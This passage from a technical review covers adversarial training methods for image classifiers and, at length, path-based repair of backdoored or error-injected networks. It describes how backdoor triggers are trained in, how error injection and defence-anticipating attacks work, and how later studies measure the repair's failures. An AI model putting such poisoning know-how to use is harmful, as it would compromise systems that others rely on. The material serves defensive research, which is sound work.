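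### Averaging weights during adversarial training

Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging for ordinary training. It replaces the ensemble used in fast geometric ensembling with a single network. After about three quarters of normal training, the learning rate is held constant or cycled, and the weights are saved at the end of each epoch or cycle. The final network uses the plain average of the saved weights, with recomputed batch-normalisation statistics.

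Training with a fairly high learning rate keeps the weights moving around a low-loss region, so they don't settle at its centre. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the saved weights behave like samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. With millions of dimensions, nearly all such samples lie at about the same distance from the minimum. The average of 25 independent samples lies about a fifth as far from it.

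Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate for 300 epochs. Individual networks from the run had an accuracy of about 65%, while averaging the weights of those from epoch 140 onwards gave 81.7%. The gain over a well-tuned conventional schedule is much smaller. With the same architecture and one normal training budget, accuracy was 80.82% without averaging and 81.46% with it.

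They also compared averaging the weights with averaging the outputs of networks from a 20-epoch run of fast geometric ensembling. The weight-averaged network and the ensemble gave the same label for 95.26% of the test images, whereas consecutive networks in the run agreed on at most 87.33%. The weight-averaged network thus reproduces most of the ensemble's decisions with a fraction of the computation needed to run the ensemble.

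Adversarial training often uses a moving average instead:

w′ ← τw′ + (1 − τ)w

Here w is the network in training and w′ is the averaged copy, which does not affect training. With τ = 0.999, each new network contributes a thousandth of the average. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used this value with batches of 512 images, so the networks in the average are typically about ten epochs old.

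*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* measured the effect of stochastic weight averaging on five kinds of adversarial training, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. ARoW is the paper's proposed method, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Training method | Clean, without averaging | Clean, with averaging | AutoAttack, without averaging | AutoAttack, with averaging |
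|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 86.88% | 87.02% | 51.35% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.48% | 85.86% | 53.16% | 54.31% |
| HAT | 87.53% | 86.98% | 53.38% | 54.63% |
| ARoW | 87.60% | 87.59% | 52.95% | 55.21% |
| MART | 84.69% | 78.41% | 50.95% | 48.94% |

Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.15 to 2.63 points for four of the five methods, with almost no change in clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports standard errors of at most 0.17 points for these gains, which are many times larger. Averaging made MART, the fifth method, worse on both measures.

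Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging works best when the networks are about equally robust. Robust overfitting breaks this condition because later networks are less robust, and the moving average gives the earlier, more robust ones less and less weight. CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with a piece of another, prevents this overfitting. Without averaging, it reached about the same peak robust accuracy as ordinary cropping, but with averaging it was 3.06 points better. Their best network reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a record in 2021 for training without additional data.

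Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the gain to the same effect as in an ensemble, since the networks being averaged have similar overall accuracy but differ on individual images. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) mentions that averaging may also help because it reduces noise and may act much like lowering the learning rate. Rebuffi and colleagues also observed that the averaged network briefly lost accuracy just after a sudden drop in the learning rate, because it combined very different weights.

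### Soups of robust networks

A model soup is a weighted average of networks that several separate training runs have fine-tuned from one starting network. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* applies this to networks that resist different kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the recipe has three steps:

1. Train a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially for 200 epochs against one norm, such as ℓ∞.
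2. Make two copies, and fine-tune each for 10 epochs against one of the other norms.
3. Mix the weights of the three networks in chosen proportions, without further training.

As the proportions shift from the ℓ∞ network towards its ℓ1 copy, the soup gradually loses ℓ∞ robustness and gains ℓ1 robustness. A defender can therefore choose the balance after training, whereas a network trained on several norms at once has a fixed balance. With three networks and proportions in steps of 0.2, there are 21 soups to choose from.

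Weight averaging works here because the copies are fine-tuned from the same network. They inherit the same units in the same order, so averaging combines units that still have similar functions. A short fine-tuning run also tends to keep the copies close together, where averaging weights is nearly the same as averaging outputs. Independently trained networks have neither advantage. The starting network must already be robust, because a few epochs of fine-tuning can adapt existing robustness to another norm but do not work well from an ordinary network.

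The best soup had 42.0% union accuracy, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞, about 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. A network fine-tuned on the worst of the three perturbations for each image reached 47.2%. The soup was thus about five points less accurate, but it required no training on several attacks together. These figures come from a 40-step version of PGD with an adaptive step size, and the full AutoAttack might lower them. The soup's result is not comparable with ERMC-1's nearly identical union accuracy in the previous section, because ERMC-1 used a much smaller network and an ℓ2 limit twice as large.

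Some soups were more robust in a single norm than the specialist for that norm. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of 90% ℓ∞ network and 10% ℓ2 copy had the highest ℓ∞ accuracy. On ImageNet, the best mixture lay slightly beyond the ℓ∞ network, on the side away from the ℓ2 copy. A search limited to points between the trained networks can therefore miss better mixtures.

The same paper also tests soups on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. For each version, it selects the best of 460 soups using about 1,000 labelled images. Average accuracy over eight test sets was 64.24%, compared with 60.14% for the best single-network baseline, which was not adapted using such images. One soup used for all eight sets reached 59.46%. These results concern distribution shift and do not measure how the chosen soups would perform under adversarial attack.

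### Flatness under attack

A soup or a moving average works only if the loss stays low for some distance around the networks it combines. One can also train for this property directly. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method by Wu and colleagues, adds a second worst case to adversarial training. As *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) describes it, the method penalises the most harmful small change to the weights. In the notation used for robust loss, it looks for:

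min over w of max over small v of R(w + v)

After the attacker changes the images, the trainer shifts the weights by v in the direction that raises the robust loss R. The update then lowers the loss at the shifted weights, which favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has low robust loss. The aim is to narrow the gap between robustness on training images and on test images. Rebuffi and colleagues cite a similar explanation for weight averaging, that it leads to a flatter robust loss.

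Adversarial weight perturbation flattens the robust loss and not just the clean loss, and the earlier classifier with weights (1, u) shows why this matters. Its clean loss on the input (1, 0) does not depend on u. If the weights can move by a distance of 0.05, the worst move lowers the first weight to 0.95 and raises the clean loss from 0.313 to 0.327, whatever the value of u. By this measure, u = 0 and u = 4 are equally flat, although the classifier is easier to attack at u = 4. Training for a flat clean loss therefore does not favor a smaller u, whereas adversarial weight perturbation does, because it uses the loss on the attacked input.

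### Sharpness-aware paths

Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, train an entire path to be flat, using the ordinary loss. Their path is a cubic Bézier curve with two control points, which can bend differently near each end. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a random t, and compute the gradient of the clean loss at φ(t).
2. Move the weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction of this gradient, where the loss is higher.
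3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted point.
4. Use this second gradient to update both control points.

The update averages over four values of t. The change made little difference to accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The midpoint of the ResNet-18 path had 92.33% accuracy, compared with 92.07% on a standard path between the same endpoints. But the path was flatter, since the worst nearby change in weights raised the loss at the midpoint by 0.36 instead of 0.69.

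The differences were larger on blurred images. The table gives results for the midpoints of the ResNet-18 paths at the strongest of five blur levels. Calatrava and colleagues measure the barrier relative to the endpoints' average loss.

| Blur | Accuracy, standard path | Accuracy, sharpness-aware path | Barrier, standard path | Barrier, sharpness-aware path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 30.27% | 35.98% | +0.38 | −1.36 |
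| Defocus | 46.35% | 52.44% | +0.22 | −0.91 |
| Glass | 40.28% | 41.00% | +0.54 | −0.31 |
| Motion | 55.38% | 58.79% | +0.33 | −0.41 |

A negative barrier means that the midpoint's loss is lower than the average of the endpoints' losses, but not necessarily lower than both. For example, if the endpoints had losses of 2 and 6, a midpoint with a loss of 3 would have a barrier of −1 and still be worse than the first endpoint.

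A negative barrier also does not show that flatness caused the improvement. The endpoints had 30 epochs of ordinary training, and the path had another 50 epochs with the sharpness-aware objective. For VGG-16, even the standard path had a negative barrier under all four kinds of blur, reaching −0.63 for Gaussian blur. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the additional training or from mixing weights. Calatrava and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of endpoints per architecture and did not try endpoints trained for flatness. Another useful control would be a single network trained with the sharpness-aware method for the same number of epochs.

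One of their headline figures, a 26.7-fold reduction in the variance of the loss along the ResNet-18 path (from 0.056 to 0.0021), also looks doubtful. They report an average loss of 0.244 and a peak of 0.285 for the standard path. Nonnegative losses with that average and peak cannot have a variance above about 0.010, so the 26.7-fold reduction cannot be right unless the figures describe different data.

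These tests measure robustness to distribution shift. Blur doesn't depend on the network being tested, whereas an adversarial attack is designed to exploit a particular network's weaknesses. Calatrava and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks and left PGD and FGSM to future work. They also caution that flatness in weight space need not make a network robust to changes in its input. The two-weight classifier is an example of this.

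## Repairing backdoored or corrupted models with a path

Many people download trained networks, and whoever published a network may have tampered with it. Zhao and colleagues propose repairing such a network by connecting it to a second network with a path, training the path on a small set of trusted images, and keeping a network from partway along the path. This removed nearly all of the tampering in their experiments, but the method did much worse in later tests against other attacks.

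### Backdoors and injected errors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and usually changes their labels to a target label. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but gives the target label to images that contain the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the target label.

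An error-injection attack changes the weights of a trained network so that it misclassifies a few chosen images and classifies all others as before. An attacker can do this on a deployed system by flipping bits in its memory, for example with a laser beam.

Both attacks change the model's weights, whereas PGD and other evasion attacks leave the weights alone and compute a new perturbation for each image. A backdoor attacker computes nothing at test time if the same trigger works on every image, and an error-injection attacker does not alter the images at all. Because the damage is in the weights, a defender may be able to undo it by moving to a different point in weight space.

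### The repair procedure

The repair has three steps:

1. Take two suspect networks of the same design. If there is only one, fine-tune a copy of it on the trusted images and use the copy as the second network.
2. Join the two networks with a quadratic Bézier curve, and train its control point on the trusted images for 100 epochs.
3. Choose a value of t, keep the network φ(t), and discard the endpoints.

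The endpoints stay fixed, so they keep their backdoors. At t = 0.1, the repaired network's weights are a weighted average of the first suspect network (81%), the control point (18%) and the second suspect network (1%).

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues put a white block in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images and relabelled these images as class 1. They trained two networks on this data, and the attack succeeded on at least 98% of triggered images for both. They took the trusted images from the original test set and used 5,000 other test images for evaluation.

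The table compares path repair with fine-tuning one of the suspect networks on the same trusted images, also for 100 epochs.

| Network and dataset | Trusted images | Clean accuracy, path | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | Attack success, path | Attack success, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% | 84% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% | 74% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
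| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63% | 46% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 87% | 85% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% | 83% | 2.3% | 20% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 67% | 72% | 5.3% | 18% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 2,500 | 96% | 96% | 2.5% | 14% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 89% | 89% | 4.3% | 63% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 50 | 82% | 76% | 16% | 60% |
| VGG, SVHN | 2,500 | 95% | 93% | 2% | 11% |
| VGG, SVHN | 250 | 87% | 89% | 9% | 30% |
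| VGG, SVHN | 50 | 75% | 77% | 22% | 61% |

An attack success rate of 1% or 2% means the backdoor is gone, since networks trained from scratch on the trusted images, which never had a backdoor, had similar rates. Those networks were poor classifiers, though, and VGG reached only 50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with 2,500 images. Pruning removes filters that have little effect on the output and then fine-tunes the rest. In the same setting, it kept as much clean accuracy as the path but left an attack success rate of 43%.

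Zhao and colleagues conclude that the path method consistently keeps more clean accuracy than the other methods while holding attack success low. Their figures only partly support this. For VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removes the backdoor just as well, but the path keeps more clean accuracy. For ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 50 images, fine-tuning keeps more clean accuracy than the path (72% against 67%) but leaves attack success higher (18% against 5.3%). The path's advantage is clearest for ResNet on SVHN with 250 images, where both methods keep 89% clean accuracy but fine-tuning leaves attack success at 63%.

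Fine-tuning might have done better with other settings. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, a learning rate of 0.01 gave higher clean accuracy than the path but left attack success at about 40%. A rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor faster but lowered clean accuracy more. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which setting has worked, which is a fair argument against fine-tuning. But the path method has a similar problem, because the user must choose t, which was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7 depending on the network and dataset.

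The repair also worked when the two networks were trained on differently poisoned data, with triggers on 30% and 10% of the images, and in a test on CIFAR-100.

The method is less convincing when the user has only one suspect network. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a backdoored VGG on 2,000 trusted images, which removed the trigger's effect. They then connected the original to this copy with a path. When they used 250 images to train the path, the backdoor had disappeared by t = 0.25, but the network at that point had lower clean accuracy than the copy. In this case, the user would have done better to keep the copy.

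### Injected errors

In the error-injection experiments, Zhao and colleagues changed the weights of two networks so that both misclassified the same four images but kept their answers on 996 others. Each successful error therefore adds 25 percentage points to the attack success rate. Path repair reduced that rate to 0% for both network designs on both datasets, even with only 50 trusted images.

They write that only the path and training from scratch achieve this, but fine-tuning also reached 0% for VGG on CIFAR-10 with every number of trusted images. In the other settings, at most one of the four errors remained after fine-tuning. Almost any further training therefore seems to remove injected errors easily, probably because the attacker fits the weights so closely to a few images.

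The path gave higher clean accuracy, 92% against 88% for VGG on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images. However, the two networks had only 88% and 86% before the attack, which lowered them to 78% and 75%. Undoing the damage would not raise accuracy to 92%, so some of the gain must have another source, such as the additional training.

### Why the trigger stops working

A small example suggests how a path trained on clean images can remove a backdoor, even though the training images contain no triggers.

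Suppose a network gives an image a score of 3 and classifies it correctly as long as the score is positive. One hidden ReLU unit responds only to the trigger, which has value 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of −2, so the trigger lowers the score by 4, to −1. This unit is the first hidden unit in network A and the second in network B, and the other unit in each network has zero weights.

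Clean images never activate either unit, so training on them leaves the control point's values for these weights where they started, halfway between A and B. For these weights the curve is simply the straight line. If curve training keeps the score on the clean image at 3, the triggered image fares as follows:

| t | Effect of the trigger | Score of the triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −1 |
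| 0.1 | −3.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.2 | −2.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 |

The backdoor fails from about t = 0.15 onwards because mixing the networks weakens both units, and clean training does not restore them. The backdoor's effect would fade faster in a deeper network. If the trigger's signal passed through ten layers, with A and B using separate units in each, only 35% of it would remain at t = 0.1. But if A and B used the same unit, the trigger would lower the score by 4 at every t, and the path would not remove the backdoor. If this explanation is right, the repair depends on endpoints that implement the backdoor in different places, which is usual for independently trained networks but not for a network and its fine-tuned copy.

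Zhao and colleagues give a different explanation, based on input gradients. For each image, they compared the loss gradient of a network on the path with that of an endpoint. They measured the distance between the two gradients as (1 − s)/2, where s is their cosine similarity, so it is 0 for gradients in the same direction and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. The distance was consistently larger for triggered images than for clean ones. They reason that when the loss on an image stays constant along the path, a network on the path will behave like the endpoint near that image if their gradients are similar, but not if they differ.

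The measurement is consistent with a successful repair but does not explain why the repair works. A network that has stopped responding to the trigger labels triggered images differently, so its gradients on those images probably change too. The assumption of constant loss also fails for these images, because their classification changes along the path.

They also tested whether any large change to the weights would remove the backdoor. They made 1,000 copies of a backdoored network and added random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints' values for that weight. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the copies averaged about 21% clean accuracy and 97% attack success. Random movement therefore does not repair a network, and the direction of the path matters. But noise of this size moves a network about as far as the distance between the endpoints,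 while the network at t = 0.1 is probably much closer to the first endpoint. Noise scaled to that smaller distance would have been a better control.

### An attacker who expects the repair

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to poison the path in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested this attack with VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker first trains two backdoored networks. The attacker then trains a curve between them on poisoned data, adjusting the endpoints and the control point until the backdoor works along the whole curve. The attacker publishes only the two endpoints, and the defender trains a new curve between them on trusted images.

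The repair still worked, but only for most networks between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, compared with most of those between 0.1 and 0.9 in the basic experiment. At t = 0.27, with 2,500 trusted images, the repaired network had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success. Fine-tuning did almost as well, with 88% and 4.1%. A defender who chose t = 0.1 because it worked in the basic experiment could have left the backdoor working.

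### Choosing t without knowing the trigger

In practice, a defender can't measure attack success and has to choose t from clean accuracy alone. Zhao and colleagues recommend moving along the path from an endpoint until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, because they expect a network that far along to have lost the backdoor too. They suggest a drop of 6 percentage points if the defender can measure accuracy on a full test set.

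A defender with only the trusted images can use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into five groups, trains the path on four, measures accuracy on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested. The researchers suggest using an accuracy drop of 10 percentage points here because the estimates are noisier. They also advise using more than 50 trusted images, since with 50 each group has ten, and a single image changes a group's accuracy by 10 points.

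This rule would not select the networks behind the best published results. The backdoored VGG networks for CIFAR-10 had 85% and 87% clean accuracy, and the repaired network at t = 0.1 had 88%, so accuracy had not dropped. A defender following the rule would continue along the path until accuracy fell to about 80%, below the 84% that fine-tuning kept while also removing the backdoor. The 6-point figure also comes from curves on which the attack success was already known. It is a reasonable guess for similar triggers, but a different backdoor may not disappear by the same point.

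### Tests against other triggers

The original experiments used one kind of trigger, a small block in a fixed corner, but known attacks are much more varied. The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defences and covers 11,492 pairings of the two. Most later tests of path repair come from researchers presenting a new attack or a competing defence. They had some interest in seeing path repair fail, but their results largely agree.

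In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to generate a different trigger for every image. A trigger made for one image usually fails on another. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.32% of images. Along a repair path trained on 2,500 clean images, attack success stayed within 20 points of clean accuracy. They conclude that path repair cannot remove this backdoor.

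*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compared several defences against six attacks, using 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The paper's own method fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, then trains the original to attend to the same parts of each image as the copy. The table shows attack success after each defence for a small wide residual network. The reflection attack used a dataset of traffic signs, and the others used CIFAR-10.

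| Attack | Fine-tuning | Path repair | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard in a corner | 17.18% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Square derived from the network | 71.76% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 36.60% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| Corner grid with correct labels | 75.08% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 9.18% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Reflections | 14.38% | 8.76% | 3.18% |
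| Average | 37.36% | 25.59% | 7.22% |

Path repair handled the corner checkerboard well, as in the original experiments, but left much of the backdoor in three of the six cases. It did worse than fine-tuning against random noise. Li and colleagues suspect that complicated, noise-like triggers interfere with training the path. Both path repair and attention distillation removed nearly all the backdoors with 20% of the clean data.

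However, they used the same backdoored network at both ends of the path, which makes the path a loop. At t = 0.3, its network is a mixture of 58% of the backdoored network and 42% of the control point, which is little more than a fine-tuned copy. When they replaced one end with a fine-tuned copy, as in the single-network version of the repair, attack success rose for all six attacks, to 70.65% for random noise. Neither test used two independently trained networks.

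*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) reports an attack on networks that follow an object through a video. It tested a repair path between two independent endpoints, which were backdoored trackers with different random starts. At t = 0.5, precision on attacked videos was 17.27% with 5% of the clean data and 22.05% with 10%, compared with 25.52% for the setting without clean data. Lower precision means a more effective attack, so the repair did not help. Independent endpoints are therefore not always enough, although the two-unit example might suggest otherwise. The attack may change units that the tracker also needs for ordinary videos, and clean training would then preserve those changes.

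*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) uses backdoors to protect datasets from unauthorised use. Its backdoor makes a network misclassify triggered images without steering them to a fixed label. The backdoor partly survived both path repair and attention distillation, probably because both include fine-tuning, which has little effect on this type of backdoor.

### Endpoints with the same backdoor in different places

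Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, trace the weakness of the single-network version to its endpoints. A network and its slightly fine-tuned copy lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, so the backdoor keeps working all along the curve between them. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), creates a more distant endpoint by reordering the network's own units:

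1. Copy the backdoored network, and permute the copy's units so that they match those of the original as badly as possible. The copy still computes the same function.
2. Train a Bézier curve between the two on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4. It has lost much of the backdoor, but also some clean accuracy.
3. Reorder this network's units to match the original as well as possible, train a second curve between them, and again take the network at t = 0.4. This restores much of the clean accuracy.
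4. Fine-tune the result slightly, and repeat the procedure twice more.

Neuron alignment normally helps because matched units keep their function along the path. This method does the reverse. It deliberately mismatches the units, which destroys their original functions, and the clean images restore only the functions needed for the ordinary task. In the two-unit example, reordering the units turns network A into network B, so a defender who has only A can create the second endpoint.

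The paper's theorem gives weaker support than the experiments. It shows that misaligned endpoints have a higher upper bound on the loss along the curve, including the loss on triggered images, but the loss itself need not be higher. The similar theorem by Tatro and colleagues has the same limitation. Peng and colleagues also point out that this earlier theorem applies only to straight lines, although Tatro and colleagues claimed it for Bézier curves.

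They compared TSC with seven other defences in 32 combinations of attack, dataset and share of poisoned images, giving each defence 5% of the clean training data. They counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 15%. The table shows the number of successes for six of the defences and the range of their clean accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

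| Defence | Successes out of 32 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Path repair | 2 | 82.5–85.7% |
| Fine-pruning (removes units that clean images rarely activate) | 9 | 82.8–85.1% |
| I-BAU (unlearns the worst perturbations it can find) | 13 | 69.1–74.4% |
| Neural Cleanse (reconstructs the trigger) | 18 | 71.4–84.4% |
| SAU (unlearns adversarial examples linked to the backdoor) | 29 | 67.4–76.8% |
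| TSC | 32 | 75.9–80.4% |

Path repair ranked last among the defences compared, with two successes. One was against an attack that failed even without a defence, and the other was against the corner-patch attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. When the corner-patch attack poisoned 1% of the images, its success rate after repair was 18.06%. For most of the other attacks, the success rate stayed above 80%. The repaired networks kept their full clean accuracy, which suggests that the repair had hardly changed them.

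This comparison covers the version for a single suspect network, so it doesn't overturn the original results for two independently trained ones. But the single-network version matters most in practice, because a user who downloads a network will rarely have a second one with the same architecture from a separate training run.

TSC lowers clean accuracy by several points, for example from 84.90% to 75.88% in one ImageNet100 case. It also removed backdoors from image encoders trained without labels, including CLIP, which matches images with text. Path repair failed completely on CLIP. Peng and colleagues report that TSC withstood an attacker who anticipates the method by training a whole curve of backdoored networks and publishing the network at one end.

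### Removing a backdoor for good

A backdoor may return even after a defence has lowered its attack success rate. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined the straight lines between purified networks and the backdoored networks they came from. Existing defences tended to produce networks that had low attack success but were still close to the backdoored ones, which made them less robust to a renewed attack. A more thorough method kept the backdoor inactive along the line until the backdoored network contributed more than 80% of the interpolated weights.

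A network repaired at t = 0.1 takes 81% of its weights from one backdoored endpoint, so the repair could be fragile. However, the control point, which contributes 18%, may move the network in a more useful direction than the straight line does. Measuring how much further training on poisoned images it takes to bring the backdoor back would show how fragile the repair is.

A repaired network can match the original's clean accuracy and still fail on images that the original classified correctly, since two networks with 88% accuracy may misclassify different images. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) therefore distinguishes a repaired network's overall clean accuracy from how well it preserves the original's performance.

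Other recent defences combine several networks without training a path. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) notes that such methods need fewer assumptions and less computation than retraining. Its method exchanges parts between networks and reportedly works even when several of them share the same backdoor.

### Repaired networks and adversarial examples

Repair removes a backdoored network's learned response to one trigger, which the attacker chose beforehand. An evasion attacker instead uses the repaired network's gradients to choose a perturbation after the repair.

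In the two-unit example, the trigger lowers the score by only 2 at t = 0.5, so the image keeps its correct label. But the network still responds to the trigger's input, and an attacker who can raise that input from 1 to 2 lowers the score by 4 and succeeds again. PGD would find this change, and in a real network it can also search thousands of input directions unrelated to the original backdoor.

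Training the path on clean images does not prevent this. If both suspect networks were adversarially trained, the repaired network could be easier to attack than either of them, because a path trained on clean images has a robust loss barrier between its endpoints.
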